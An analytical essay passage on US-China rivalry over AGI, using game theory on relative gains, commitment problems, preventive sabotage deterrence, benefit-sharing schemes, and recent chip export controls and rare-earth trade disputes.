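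This is roughly how the United States and China see each other in AI, and Snidal accepts that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. Cooperation would be more likely if Europe, India or Japan became powerful enough in AI to worry both countries, since each would then lose ground to a third power by refusing to deal with the other. But if those economies joined an American or a Chinese bloc, there would again be only two sides.

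Snidal also finds that relative gains matter much less when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma. How much less depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back, while a country that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets nothing. By Grieco's formula, racing alone becomes attractive only if k is above 4. In Abraham and colleagues' game with a shared cost of 20, each country gets 60 if both hold back, while a lone racer gets 56 and its rival 24, so a k above 0.125 is enough. Concern for relative gains is therefore least likely to start a race that both sides consider extremely dangerous.

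### Profits in markets with few sellers

Countries may also fight over shares because part of what they want is in fixed supply. The blog post argues that states come close to war only over things they can divide, such as territory, where a better deal for one is worse for the other. In 1993 China and India agreed to respect a border that China had largely imposed in 1962. Both may have benefited from the goodwill that followed, but India still had less territory than it wanted. AGI could likewise make both the United States and China richer, but they would still have to divide profits, materials and influence.

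In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed how governments can end up competing for profits. In their model, two companies, one from country A and one from country B, sell the same product in a third country. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make, and the price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. Without subsidies, each company sells 30 units at a price of 40 and earns 900. If A's government subsidises its company, that company sells more and its rival does best by selling less. The table shows each country's profit after deducting the subsidy.

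| | A's profit | B's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidies | 900 | 900 | 40 |
| A pays 22.5 per unit | 1,013 | 506 | 32.5 |
| Both pay 18 per unit | 648 | 648 | 28 |

If only A subsidises, A gains 113 and B loses 394. If each government chooses its best subsidy given the other's, both countries earn less than they did without subsidies, and only customers in the third country gain. Europe or India could benefit if the United States and China both subsidised AI exports.

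This kind of rivalry lasts only if the market stays too small, relative to the cost of entry, for other sellers to join. Suppose entry costs 900 and the market is just large enough for two companies to break even. If the market grew to four times its size, five could break even. AGI might therefore end the rivalry by making the market much larger. But if the cost of building a competitive model also quadrupled, there would still be room for only two.

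This mechanism looks weak for AI models for now, since open models follow the best ones within months and drive prices down. It is stronger in chipmaking. ASML spent about two decades developing the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it is still the only company that makes them. A government might reasonably expect a lead there to bring high profits for many years.

### Chips, electricity and rare earths

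AI industries also compete for inputs that suppliers cannot quickly produce more of, so a country that buys more leaves less for its rival. It could also buy more than it needs in order to deny supplies to others. Once suppliers have time to expand, these extra purchases mostly fund new factories and mines.

| Input | What limits supply | Rough time needed to add more |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Factories and specialised machines | Two to four years for a factory; a decade or more to develop the machines independently |
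| Electricity | Power plants, transmission lines and transformers | One to two years for a solar farm; around a decade for a nuclear plant |
| Rare earths | Mines and refineries | A few years for a refinery; often more than a decade for a mine |

The United States and China do not compete directly for electricity because they don't share a power grid. A shortage limits how fast each can grow, but neither can relieve it by taking the other's supply. They can, however, compete for transformers and other equipment sold on world markets.

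Chips are closer to a shared supply. TSMC's factories in Taiwan serve customers around the world, and when one buyer reserves capacity, others can't use it. But export controls already keep Chinese companies from buying many of the best chips, so American companies compete for that capacity mainly with each other and with buyers in Europe, Japan and the Gulf. China's supply depends more on how quickly its own factories can expand.

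Rare earths, a group of metals used in the magnets of electric motors, are fairly common in the ground, but China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. If AGI leads to a boom in robots, demand for motors will rise much sooner than new mines can open. A country that controls refining could then decide whose robot factories grow first.

These shortages are all temporary, but the delays they cause matter more if growth is fast. If output doubles every year, a chip shortage that sets the follower back three years leaves the leader with eight times the follower's output. AGI might also speed up the building of factories and mines, but the leader would get that help first.

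### Dependence as a weapon

Trade can make both countries richer while giving one of them power over the other. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe how this happens in networks that run through a few central hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can spy on what passes through it or cut others off from it. After 2001, the United States traced terrorist financing with data from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions that Washington had pressed for.

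AGI sold through data centres could give its owner power over countries that relied on it. If a follower's hospitals, factories and ministries used a foreign system, they would send it a great deal of information, and the follower would have to consider what would happen if the service stopped.

Suppose trade in AI brings the leader 10 a year and the follower 30. If the leader threatens to end the trade, the follower would give up almost 30 to prevent it, while the leader would lose only 10 by carrying out the threat. Developing its own substitute would cost the follower 5 a year but reduce its loss from a cut-off to 12. The most the leader could demand would then fall by 18, so the substitute is worth having if the follower expects such a threat in at least 28 percent of years. A follower can therefore have good reason to choose a poorer but more independent economy, even if it doesn't mind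 the leader getting richer.

The leverage lasts until the follower can switch to something else, which is quick for today's language models but slow for chips. Payment networks can stay central for decades because people want to use the one that everyone else uses. An AGI that had learned how a company worked, or that ran its robots, might be much harder to replace than today's models. Using the leverage also makes it end sooner, because every country that sees another cut off has a reason to look for alternatives.

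### What people mind in trade

Surveys give some idea of how people weigh their own country's gains against another's. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) asked 2,350 Americans in December 2013 about one proposed trade policy each with another country. The policy either created jobs in both countries or created them in one and destroyed them in the other.

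People cared a great deal about American jobs. Average support was 69 percent higher when the United States gained jobs than when it lost them. Only 22 percent were in favour when one American would lose a job and a thousand people abroad would gain one.

But on average they did not mind whether the other country gained too. On a four-point scale, support was 2.78 in one case and 2.74 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grieco's formula would predict this if k were close to zero. The exceptions were people who favour social hierarchy and people who had said in an earlier survey that trade helps one country's employment at the other's expense. Both groups preferred policies under which the other country lost jobs.

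Mutz and Kim's comparison may understate concern for relative gains, because the policies that gave the United States the larger advantage also put foreigners out of work. Some people might have liked the advantage but disliked the harm. A survey experiment with 1,733 Americans in August 2018, during the trade war with China, separated the two by asking some participants about removing import limits, which would benefit both countries. Learning that the Chinese would gain much more than Americans lowered support by 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 6. When the other country was not named, the drop was 0.29, which was not clearly different from zero.

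Other participants considered import limits that would help Americans and hurt the Chinese. Learning that the Chinese would lose more than Americans would gain lowered support by 0.57, even though that outcome meant a larger relative gain for the United States. So Americans minded China gaining more from a deal, but they did not want to hurt China more to get ahead. If people think about AGI in the same way, they would more readily support sharing less than sabotage. They might feel differently about a technology they thought could threaten their safety.

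It also matters who the rival is, though not quite as Powell's argument would suggest. The political scientist David Rousseau asked Americans about a trade agreement that would give the United States small gains and another country major ones. They were more willing to accept it with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. Japan was an ally and Russia was a former enemy with thousands of nuclear warheads, so people seem to have worried more about economic competitors than about military threats.

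### What governments and voters want from AI

Evidence about governments is harder to interpret, because they rarely explain how they weigh a rival's gains. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield studied trade between major powers over eighty years, starting in 1905. They found that countries traded more freely with allies than with other states, especially when two powers dominated the world. These findings fit both Powell's and Snidal's arguments, since an ally's wealth is less likely to fund an attack and two dominant powers have only each other to watch.

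Allies can also be rivals. According to Michael Mastanduno, American trade policy towards Japan in the late 1980s showed clear signs of seeking relative gains. Japan had no prospect of using force against the United States, but American officials may still have minded falling behind for its own sake, or they may have been protecting companies that lobbied them. A government that gives in to such lobbying can seem to care about the country's share of wealth when it mainly cares about a few industries.

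Polling suggests that Americans want their country to lead in AI but would accept slower development for the sake of safety. In a Gallup survey for SCSP in spring 2025, about four in five adults said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. About as many wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if they slowed development, and only about one in ten preferred maximum speed. Gallup did not ask how much income people would give up to stay ahead, so the results cannot be used to estimate their k. The survey also does not measure opinion in China, where public pressure affects policy differently.

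### Whether faster growth would make people less zero-sum

Slow growth seems to encourage people to see the economy as a fight over shares. The economists Sahil Chinoy, Nathan Nunn, Sandra Sequeira and Stefanie Stantcheva surveyed about 20,400 Americans for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of U.S. Political Differences*. They asked whether one group usually gains at another's expense, for example among income classes, ethnic groups or countries that trade. People who believed this about one kind of group tended to believe it about the others.

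They also used the World Values Survey, which covers dozens of countries and asks whether people can only get rich at the expense of others. People who grew up during faster economic growth were less likely to think so. This is a correlation, and slow-growing countries often have other problems, such as corruption, that could make people believe the rich got their money from everyone else. But slow growth itself is a plausible explanation, because in an economy that hardly grows, someone who gets ahead often does so at another person's expense.

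If AGI speeds up growth, it might therefore make people in every country less inclined to fight over shares. The follower in the earlier example grows by a fifth each period, which would be extraordinary if a period were a year. People who get that much richer might not care that another country is growing even faster.

The change would probably come too late to affect the race. The finding concerns growth during people's first twenty years, and someone who grows up after AGI arrives is unlikely to lead a government for several decades. The leaders who decide whether to share AGI, withhold it or sabotage a rival's will have formed their views long before it arrives. They will also have to make many of those decisions before the growth comes, while chips are scarce and nobody knows how long the lead will last.

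Some people might also feel no richer as the economy grows. If most of the income from AGI went to the owners of data centres while wages stagnated, many people would conclude that others were getting rich at their expense. A government facing such voters could find it easier to blame a foreign rival than to redistribute the income at home.

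## Whether a leader can promise restraint, and whether rivals would wait

A country pulling ahead in AGI could offer its rival a share of the gains in return for peace, as Aschenbrenner wants the United States to do with China. Such a deal would benefit both sides but fails because the leader will later be strong enough to break it, which is known as a commitment problem. A rival that expects to be cheated may decide to act while it still can.

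### Why a deal can fail even when both sides want it

War destroys resources, so there is usually a way to divide what is at stake that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why rational governments sometimes fail to agree on one. One of his explanations is that each side knows things about its strength and resolve that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. Another is that neither side can bind itself to keep an agreement, because no higher authority will enforce it.

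*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to fail in this second way. The simplest case is preventive war, in which a declining state attacks before its rival gets too strong. The same mechanism applies to disputes over things that affect future power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Advanced chips also affect future power, because a country that gives way over chips today will be weaker in the next dispute.

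Suppose a leader and a follower are dividing a prize worth 1, such as future influence over the world economy. If the follower forces a confrontation today, it has a 0.4 chance of winning the whole prize. If it waits until the leader has AGI, its chance falls to 0.05. A confrontation reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 whenever it happens.

Acting today is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the follower and leaves the leader with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Both would prefer a permanent split of 0.4 and 0.6. But after the leader has AGI, it can expect 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 from a confrontation, so it will concede at most 0.15. The follower compares 0.3 with 0.15 and acts now. If its chance of winning is p₁ today and p₂ later, and a confrontation costs each side c, it acts whenever

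p₁ − p₂ > 2c

Here the shift in power is 0.35 and the combined cost of conflict is 0.2. Even 0.15 overstates what the follower would get by waiting. It would lose 0.05 on average in a later confrontation, so it would have to accept an offer of nothing.

The example makes the strong assumptions that a confrontation settles the matter permanently, the winner takes everything, both governments know all the numbers, and the shift happens all at once. It also assumes that the future matters so much more than the present that nothing the leader pays beforehand makes much difference.

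If power shifts gradually, the leader can pay the follower to wait. The table assumes that the prize brings in the same income every year, that both sides discount the future by 5 percent a year, and that the leader never pays more than it has to.

| Time over which the follower's chance falls from 0.4 to 0.05 | Share of the first year's income it would need in order to wait |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 600% |
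| 5 years | 163% |
| 10 years | 97% |
| 20 years | 63% |
| 30 years | 52% |

If the shift takes less than about nine and a half years, the leader cannot keep the peace even by giving up all of each year's income. If it takes thirty years, giving up about half at first and less later is enough, and the leader still ends up better off than if it had fought. People who expect AGI to transform economies within a few years should therefore worry much more about preventive action than those who expect adoption to take decades.

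### Not knowing when AGI will arrive, or who is ahead

Doubt that AGI will bring a decisive shift usually makes waiting more attractive to the follower. Suppose the follower gets 0.4 of the prize under today's arrangements and would keep it if the leader never pulled away. It should act only if it thinks the chance of a decisive shift is above 40 percent. If the leader raised the follower's share to 0.5, the most the leader would concede today, that threshold would rise to 57 percent.

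Uncertainty about who will win can also keep the peace. If the follower overtakes the leader, it will be the one that can expect at least 0.85, so it should wait if it thinks its chance of overtaking is above 21 percent. The leader should wait if it thinks its own chance of winning is above 50 percent. If both put the follower's chance at 30 percent, for example, neither has reason to act.

Rivals may disagree about who would win, however, and it is hard for them to share what they know. Fearon describes how Russia refused to compromise with Japan before their war of 1904 because its leaders were almost sure they would win. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, based partly on better intelligence about Russian weaknesses. Japan could not correct Russia's mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a boast, and revealing Japan's plans would have made those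 plans less likely to work.

If a government with a secret AGI project claimed to be far ahead, its rival might think it was bluffing, or might believe it and attack. If it claimed to be behind, its rival would suspect a trick. The government could prove its claim by showing what its systems can do, but this might help the rival copy or defend against them.

More information would not always help prevent conflict. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight Germany in 1939 as it became surer of what Hitler wanted. Inspections of AI projects could calm a follower that had overestimated the leader, but they could also convince another that it had only a year left to act.

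### Whether an economic lead creates the same pressure

Fearon's later work suggests that nuclear weapons remove most of the pressure. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he compares great-power conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which depend on size and strength, and nuclear crises to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A poorer country can win if it cares more about the outcome, and it will usually care more about its own survival than its rival cares about conquering it.

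On this view, falling behind economically does not reduce the follower's chances from 0.4 to 0.05 when its survival is at stake, because its weapons still work. A confrontation would also do far more harm than the example's 0.1. If a nuclear war would do 0.5 of harm to each side, acting now is worth 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 to the follower, so it waits however far it expects to fall behind.

The follower could still have reason to act early, because some disputes are not worth a nuclear war. Fearon accepts that better technology could help a country take territory that its rival does not consider vital. A much richer leader could also expect better terms in peacetime disputes. The follower would lose less in these disputes than in a military defeat, but it could also respond with something less harmful to both sides than war, such as covert sabotage. Suppose its chance of prevailing will fall only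 from 0.4 to 0.25. If sabotage would do each side harm equal to 0.03 of the value at stake, the combined harm of 0.06 is well below the 0.15 drop, so the follower still has reason to act.

Both answers are therefore partly right. While nuclear deterrence holds, a follower has little reason to start a major war over an economic lead, but it may have good reason to use sabotage, theft or trade restrictions. The pressure to act is still weaker than in the example, because sabotage rarely has a lasting effect. A follower that delays the leader's data centre by a year may have to repeat the sabotage the next year, risking discovery and a larger conflict each time.

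A follower may also have better options than attacking the leader. Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, suggests that China might let the United States reach AGI first because it expects to put the technology to better use. An attack would then destroy research China hoped to copy. But Mueller warns that desperate governments sometimes start disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss.

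### What the exercises show about acting early

In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, American participants advised a fictional president after learning that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. They later heard that a US company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government support. In the six runs that Predd and colleagues report, participants who expected a first-mover advantage urged a more aggressive response and were more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous.

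Participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up their own country's, while those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Many wanted the government to be able to tell quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last, the most important fact in the commitment problem.

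These results show how people might reason in such a crisis, but they are weak evidence about whether a follower would attack. The participants played the American side, which had a company claiming to be first. The sessions in this series also last only two hours and require no preparation, while a real government might hesitate for months.

Leaders may also want to act early. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, recommends that U.S. officials rehearse how and when they might step in to block a Chinese AGI project, and that they prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China about AGI. China would have reason to wonder which of these recommendations the United States would follow.

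Some of this risk comes from what governments are told. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI took from the paper that war is more likely if leaders believe in powerful AI. This creates a dilemma for people who advise governments, because explaining how much AI could change the world may make an attack more likely, but keeping quiet will leave governments unprepared. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but he admits that companies looking for investment have strong reasons to oversell it.

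### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A leader would not need to promise restraint if its rivals could stop it from gaining a decisive lead. This is the idea behind "mutual assured AI malfunction", which AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to answer any bid for sole control of superintelligence with sabotage, from covert interference with training to physical damage to data centres. If every state knows this, the threat should deter them all from making such a bid.

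They think this situation already exists and want governments to make it more stable. States would agree on how each step of escalation leads to the next, keep data centres away from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres. The threat would apply to projects that could overturn the nuclear balance or escape human control, and states would keep competing to use AI in their economies and armed forces.

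The logic resembles an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, which *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses. They point out that the largest and fastest shifts in power usually come from deliberate military investment. The threat of attack can deter this investment if rivals can see it. Otherwise, a state may try to finish in secret, and its rivals may attack on suspicion.

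Suppose the leader in the worked example gets 0.6 under today's arrangements. A successful bid for dominance would give it at least 0.85, while a bid that its rival discovered in time would lead to a confrontation worth 0.5. The bid is worth making unless the chance that the rival discovers it in time is above 71 percent. To deter the leader, the rival therefore needs good intelligence as well as the ability to do damage.

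Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that neither country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. They add that there is no obvious point in AI progress at which to attack, and that intelligence about that progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. A country that reached superintelligence before its rival noticed might be able to block an attack.

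The threat could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. If each side has a 5 percent chance every year of wrongly concluding that the other is about to break away, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten years is 64 percent. Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while this arrangement depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

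A threat to answer sabotage with sabotage may not deter a follower either. Mueller writes that a state losing the race might happily trade "its rook for an opponent's queen". If each side disabled one large project, the follower would close part of the gap. A victim also may not know whom to punish. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate RAND exercise about a huge cyberattack of unknown origin. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system acting by itself.

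Hendrycks and colleagues can point to governments that at least considered preventive action. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it, and China tested a bomb in 1964. A government may tolerate a large shift in power if it is unsure that an attack would work or fears what would follow. That is encouraging for peace, but it makes the threat of sabotage less believable.

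The scheme is least suited to an economic lead. A rival might recognise a single project to build superintelligence, but a leader that pulled ahead through thousands of data centres serving factories and hospitals would never make one obvious bid for dominance. Sabotaging ordinary growth would lead to something like the mutual sabotage in Root's first game.

### Restraint, resilience and riding out the change

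Mazarr's alternative assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. He expects thousands of small advances, some of which will take years to turn into products or weapons, so neither the United States nor China will face a single moment after which it is helpless. He proposes that both countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI industries. He also proposes that the United States improve its intelligence about Chinese progress, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and make its society harder to damage. Resilience matters most in his plan, and would include dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure, improving cybersecurity, and practicing how to work through disruption.

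A promise not to attack has the same weakness as a promise to share, because a government would break it if it came to see an attack as its last chance. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, but thinks they could be a basis for further steps. His other measures could make the promises easier to keep, because an attack is less tempting when it is unlikely to work, and a country that keeps up with its rivals has no lead to prevent.

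Frelinger and Mueller's "rideout" strategy depends less on the rival's cooperation. The United States would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing military uses of AI.

The table shows how such measures would change the worked example.

| | Follower's chance now | Follower's chance later | Cost to each side | Acting now is worth | Most the leader would concede later |
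|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Leader protects its AI industry | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Follower can ride out the leader's advances | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Conflict costs twice as much | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Each measure makes a peaceful outcome possible but not certain, because the leader would be willing to concede more than the follower could gain by acting. The leader would have to concede almost as much as it was willing to, and a follower that expected it to concede less might still act.

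It also matters which side becomes more resilient. When the leader protects itself, the follower loses its ability to act now and gets nothing in return, so if it sees the defences going up, it may act before they are finished. A follower that becomes more resilient itself has less to fear from waiting. Frelinger and Mueller wrote for the United States, but if China is the follower, a similar Chinese strategy might do more to keep the peace. American officials would find that hard to welcome, because a China that could withstand American advances would also be harder to pressure.

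Resilience is also expensive, and companies may refuse to slow down or duplicate their data centres for the sake of national security. It protects a country better against attack than against relative decline. A rival could still produce ten times as much as a follower with secure networks and working missiles.

### Promises to share the gains

In a race, a transfer from the winner to the loser can make restraint more attractive, but only if the loser expects to receive it. Proposals for sharing AGI's benefits therefore depend on who could enforce them once the leader is far ahead.

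In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any profits that became extremely large relative to the world economy. The promise is easy to sign because it costs little today, but it would fall due when the company and its government had the most to gain by breaking it. If the company were American, a Chinese beneficiary would probably have to sue in an American court, and Congress could change the law first. Shareholders and voters might insist that the company keep its word, but a rival country could not force them to.

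Equity stakes would give the follower's government or citizens shares in the leader's AI companies. If a company's profits rose a hundredfold, so would the value of their shares. But the owners would still depend on the leader's courts and share registers. In a conflict, a government can quickly lose access to assets it legally owns abroad, as Russia did in 2022 when the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of its central bank reserves after the invasion of Ukraine. Seizing one country's shares would frighten other investors, which might restrain the leader while it needed their money, but might not once AGI generated enough income to fund its own expansion.

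The leader could guarantee followers access to its best AI systems on agreed terms, but it could later cut them off, raise the price or quietly provide a weaker version. A follower might not notice the weaker version until its companies had fallen behind. A treaty could provide for arbitration, but no arbitrator could make a dominant country keep serving foreign users from its data centres.

Other countries could enforce such promises for a time. If the leader still needed chipmaking machines from ASML, the Dutch government could threaten to withhold them if the leader broke its word. Europe and Japan could agree to make such threats together. Their influence would last only until the leader could make the equipment itself, which AGI might help it do.

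Mueller notes that rewards work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave well, and when neither gains much by breaking the agreement. AGI could make this hard to arrange, because the leader would need less and less from the follower.

### Paying early and counting chips

The leader could avoid the problem by paying the follower before pulling ahead. In the original example, the follower could get 0.3 by acting. The leader could match that with a payment of 0.15 now plus the 0.15 it might concede later. If the follower expected nothing later, the leader would have to pay the full 0.3 now. That would leave the leader with 0.7, still more than the 0.5 it would get from a confrontation.

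The leader might not have the money. If the prize were worth $100 trillion, a payment of 15% would be $15 trillion, nearly half of a year's American output, and the leader would owe it before AGI had brought in the income. The leader would also have to pay in a form it could not take back, such as factories and power plants in the follower's territory rather than a balance in the leader's banks.

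Handing over computing capacity would do more, because the follower could use it to avoid falling behind. If the follower's own data centres kept its later chance of winning at 0.25 instead of 0.05, the leader would be willing to concede up to 0.35. But to be safe without trusting the leader at all, the follower would have to keep its present 0.4 chance of winning, which would mean the leader giving up its entire decisive advantage.

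A leader would make such a transfer only if it took the danger of an attack seriously. Suppose it expects to keep 0.65 if it helps the follower. If it doesn't help, it expects to keep 0.85 if the follower waits and 0.5 if the follower acts. It should then help only if it thinks the follower is more than 57 percent likely to act without help. The follower therefore has reason to exaggerate its willingness to fight, so the leader has reason to ignore its threats. The leader may also fear that a stronger follower will use the new chips to overtake it or to demand more.

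Verifying computing capacity could help with both kinds of problem Fearon identified. If two countries knew roughly how many advanced chips each other had, they would disagree less about who was ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues propose tracking chips, partly through features that report their location, to keep terrorists and other rogue actors from getting them. Rivals could adapt the same methods to watch each other. Counting chips would reveal less than inspecting the models that run on them, so governments that would never let foreigners examine their software might accept it.

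Counting chips would not by itself make the leader share anything. It would help more as part of an agreement to limit the gap, for example by capping the leader's capacity at twice the follower's. New data centres take years to build, so a follower that waited would still have time to respond if the leader broke the limit. But this works only if power depends mainly on the number of chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the leader could widen its lead using the chips it already had, without changing the inspectors' count.

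## What has happened to cooperation so far

The United States now decides which chips Chinese companies may buy, and China decides which of those to let in. An agreement to count and cap chips would be a big change. If the pursuit of an AI lead destroys cooperation, trade in chips should decline first, because AGI needs huge numbers of them and few countries can make them. That trade has shrunk greatly since 2022. Joint research has held up better, and in 2026 the two governments resumed talks about AI.

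### Chips that China may not buy, or will not

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them. A year later it also restricted the slightly weaker chips that Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, had designed for Chinese customers to stay within the 2022 limits. In December 2024 it added the high-speed memory that AI chips need to the restrictions.

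The Biden administration went much further in its last full week. Its "diffusion rule" of January 2025 let eighteen allies import chips almost freely and capped how many most other countries could buy, while China stayed cut off. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful closed models. No government has come closer to building the kind of bloc Davidson describes. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. That tier included India, Poland and Switzerland.

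Washington then loosened its controls on China itself. After meeting Xi Jinping, Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers its H200, a chip two generations behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that the Commerce Department set in January 2026. They include testing in the United States, a 25 percent tariff as the chips pass through the country, and a cap on shipments to China at half of what American customers received. A government that wanted to preserve a lead would set such a cap, because it limits China's purchases relative to America's rather than to a fixed number.

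On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August the main obstacle was Beijing's case-by-case approval of imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

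By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to depend less on American technology, had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the three months to late October, then stopped shipping them without explanation. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the usual price. Either Nvidia booked most of the sales in another period or not at all, or the stockpile estimate is too high.

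Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop this by requiring licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* notes an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had estimated that by the end of 2027 rented data centres abroad would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing capacity and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. If Washington blocked both sources and China found no replacement, a country that would otherwise have had five times China's capacity would have more than eight times China's capacity.

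The rule may cost the United States very little. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could reduce Nvidia's 2027 data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Even the higher figure is less than 0.2 percent of American output. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for the same chips.

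This makes the controls a poor measure of how much Washington minds China's gains. In Grieco's formula, a leader that gives up L to cost its rival D comes out ahead if

k > L / (D − L)

where k is its concern about the gap. If Kress is right, L is close to zero and almost any concern is enough. Denying China chips during a worldwide shortage requires no great appetite for dominance. A better test would come when Nvidia had chips it could not sell elsewhere.

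### Rare earths and retaliation

On 4 April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Carmakers in several countries ran short within weeks. In October China announced much broader rules that would require foreign companies to get its permission to export goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Officials would examine each application connected with the most advanced chips or with AI research that had potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff, and three weeks later he and Xi agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year.

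The truce has survived so far. The two governments extended it to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China's Commerce Ministry said that the American rule of 16 November violated the leaders' understandings and threatened countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, although it could easily have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was "having some patience" and still had many options.

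Despite patience, trade between the United States and China has not returned to normal. In September the two countries were still discussing American shortages of rare earths, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on their agreements.

The truce works much like the repeated game of Abraham and colleagues, in which the threat of retaliation makes restraint worthwhile. Either government can see a new export rule the day it appears and respond within weeks, long before AGI could settle the contest. Each also depends on goods it cannot quickly replace, with the United States needing China's rare earths and China needing American chips. Both are trying to reduce that dependence. The Pentagon became the largest shareholder in an American rare-earth company, MP Materials, in 2025, and China is building its own chip industry.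 The truce may not last if one side succeeds first, because that side will have less to fear from breaking it.

### Research, visas and investment

American and Chinese scientists still work together on AI. Stanford's *AI Index Report* for 2023 found that the two countries' joint AI papers had roughly quadrupled since 2010 and outnumbered those of any other pair of countries. However, the number of joint papers grew by only 2.1 percent in 2021, the slowest rate in that period. *Wired* later counted papers at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In 2025, 141 of 5,290 papers (2.7 percent) had authors from institutions in both countries, compared with 134 of 4,497 (3.0 percent) the year before.

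These counts do not suggest a collapse, but they cover only published work. In a conflict over AGI, the important losses would be findings that companies stopped sharing. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically important papers for six months. But several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, have published detailed methods and let anyone download their models.

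Rivalry between countries is only part of the reason for American secrecy. OpenAI stopped describing its models in detail when its closest competitors were other American companies, so it would have had a commercial motive even without a Chinese AI industry. Chinese companies also have a commercial reason to be open, because they have fewer customers abroad and can win more by giving their models away.

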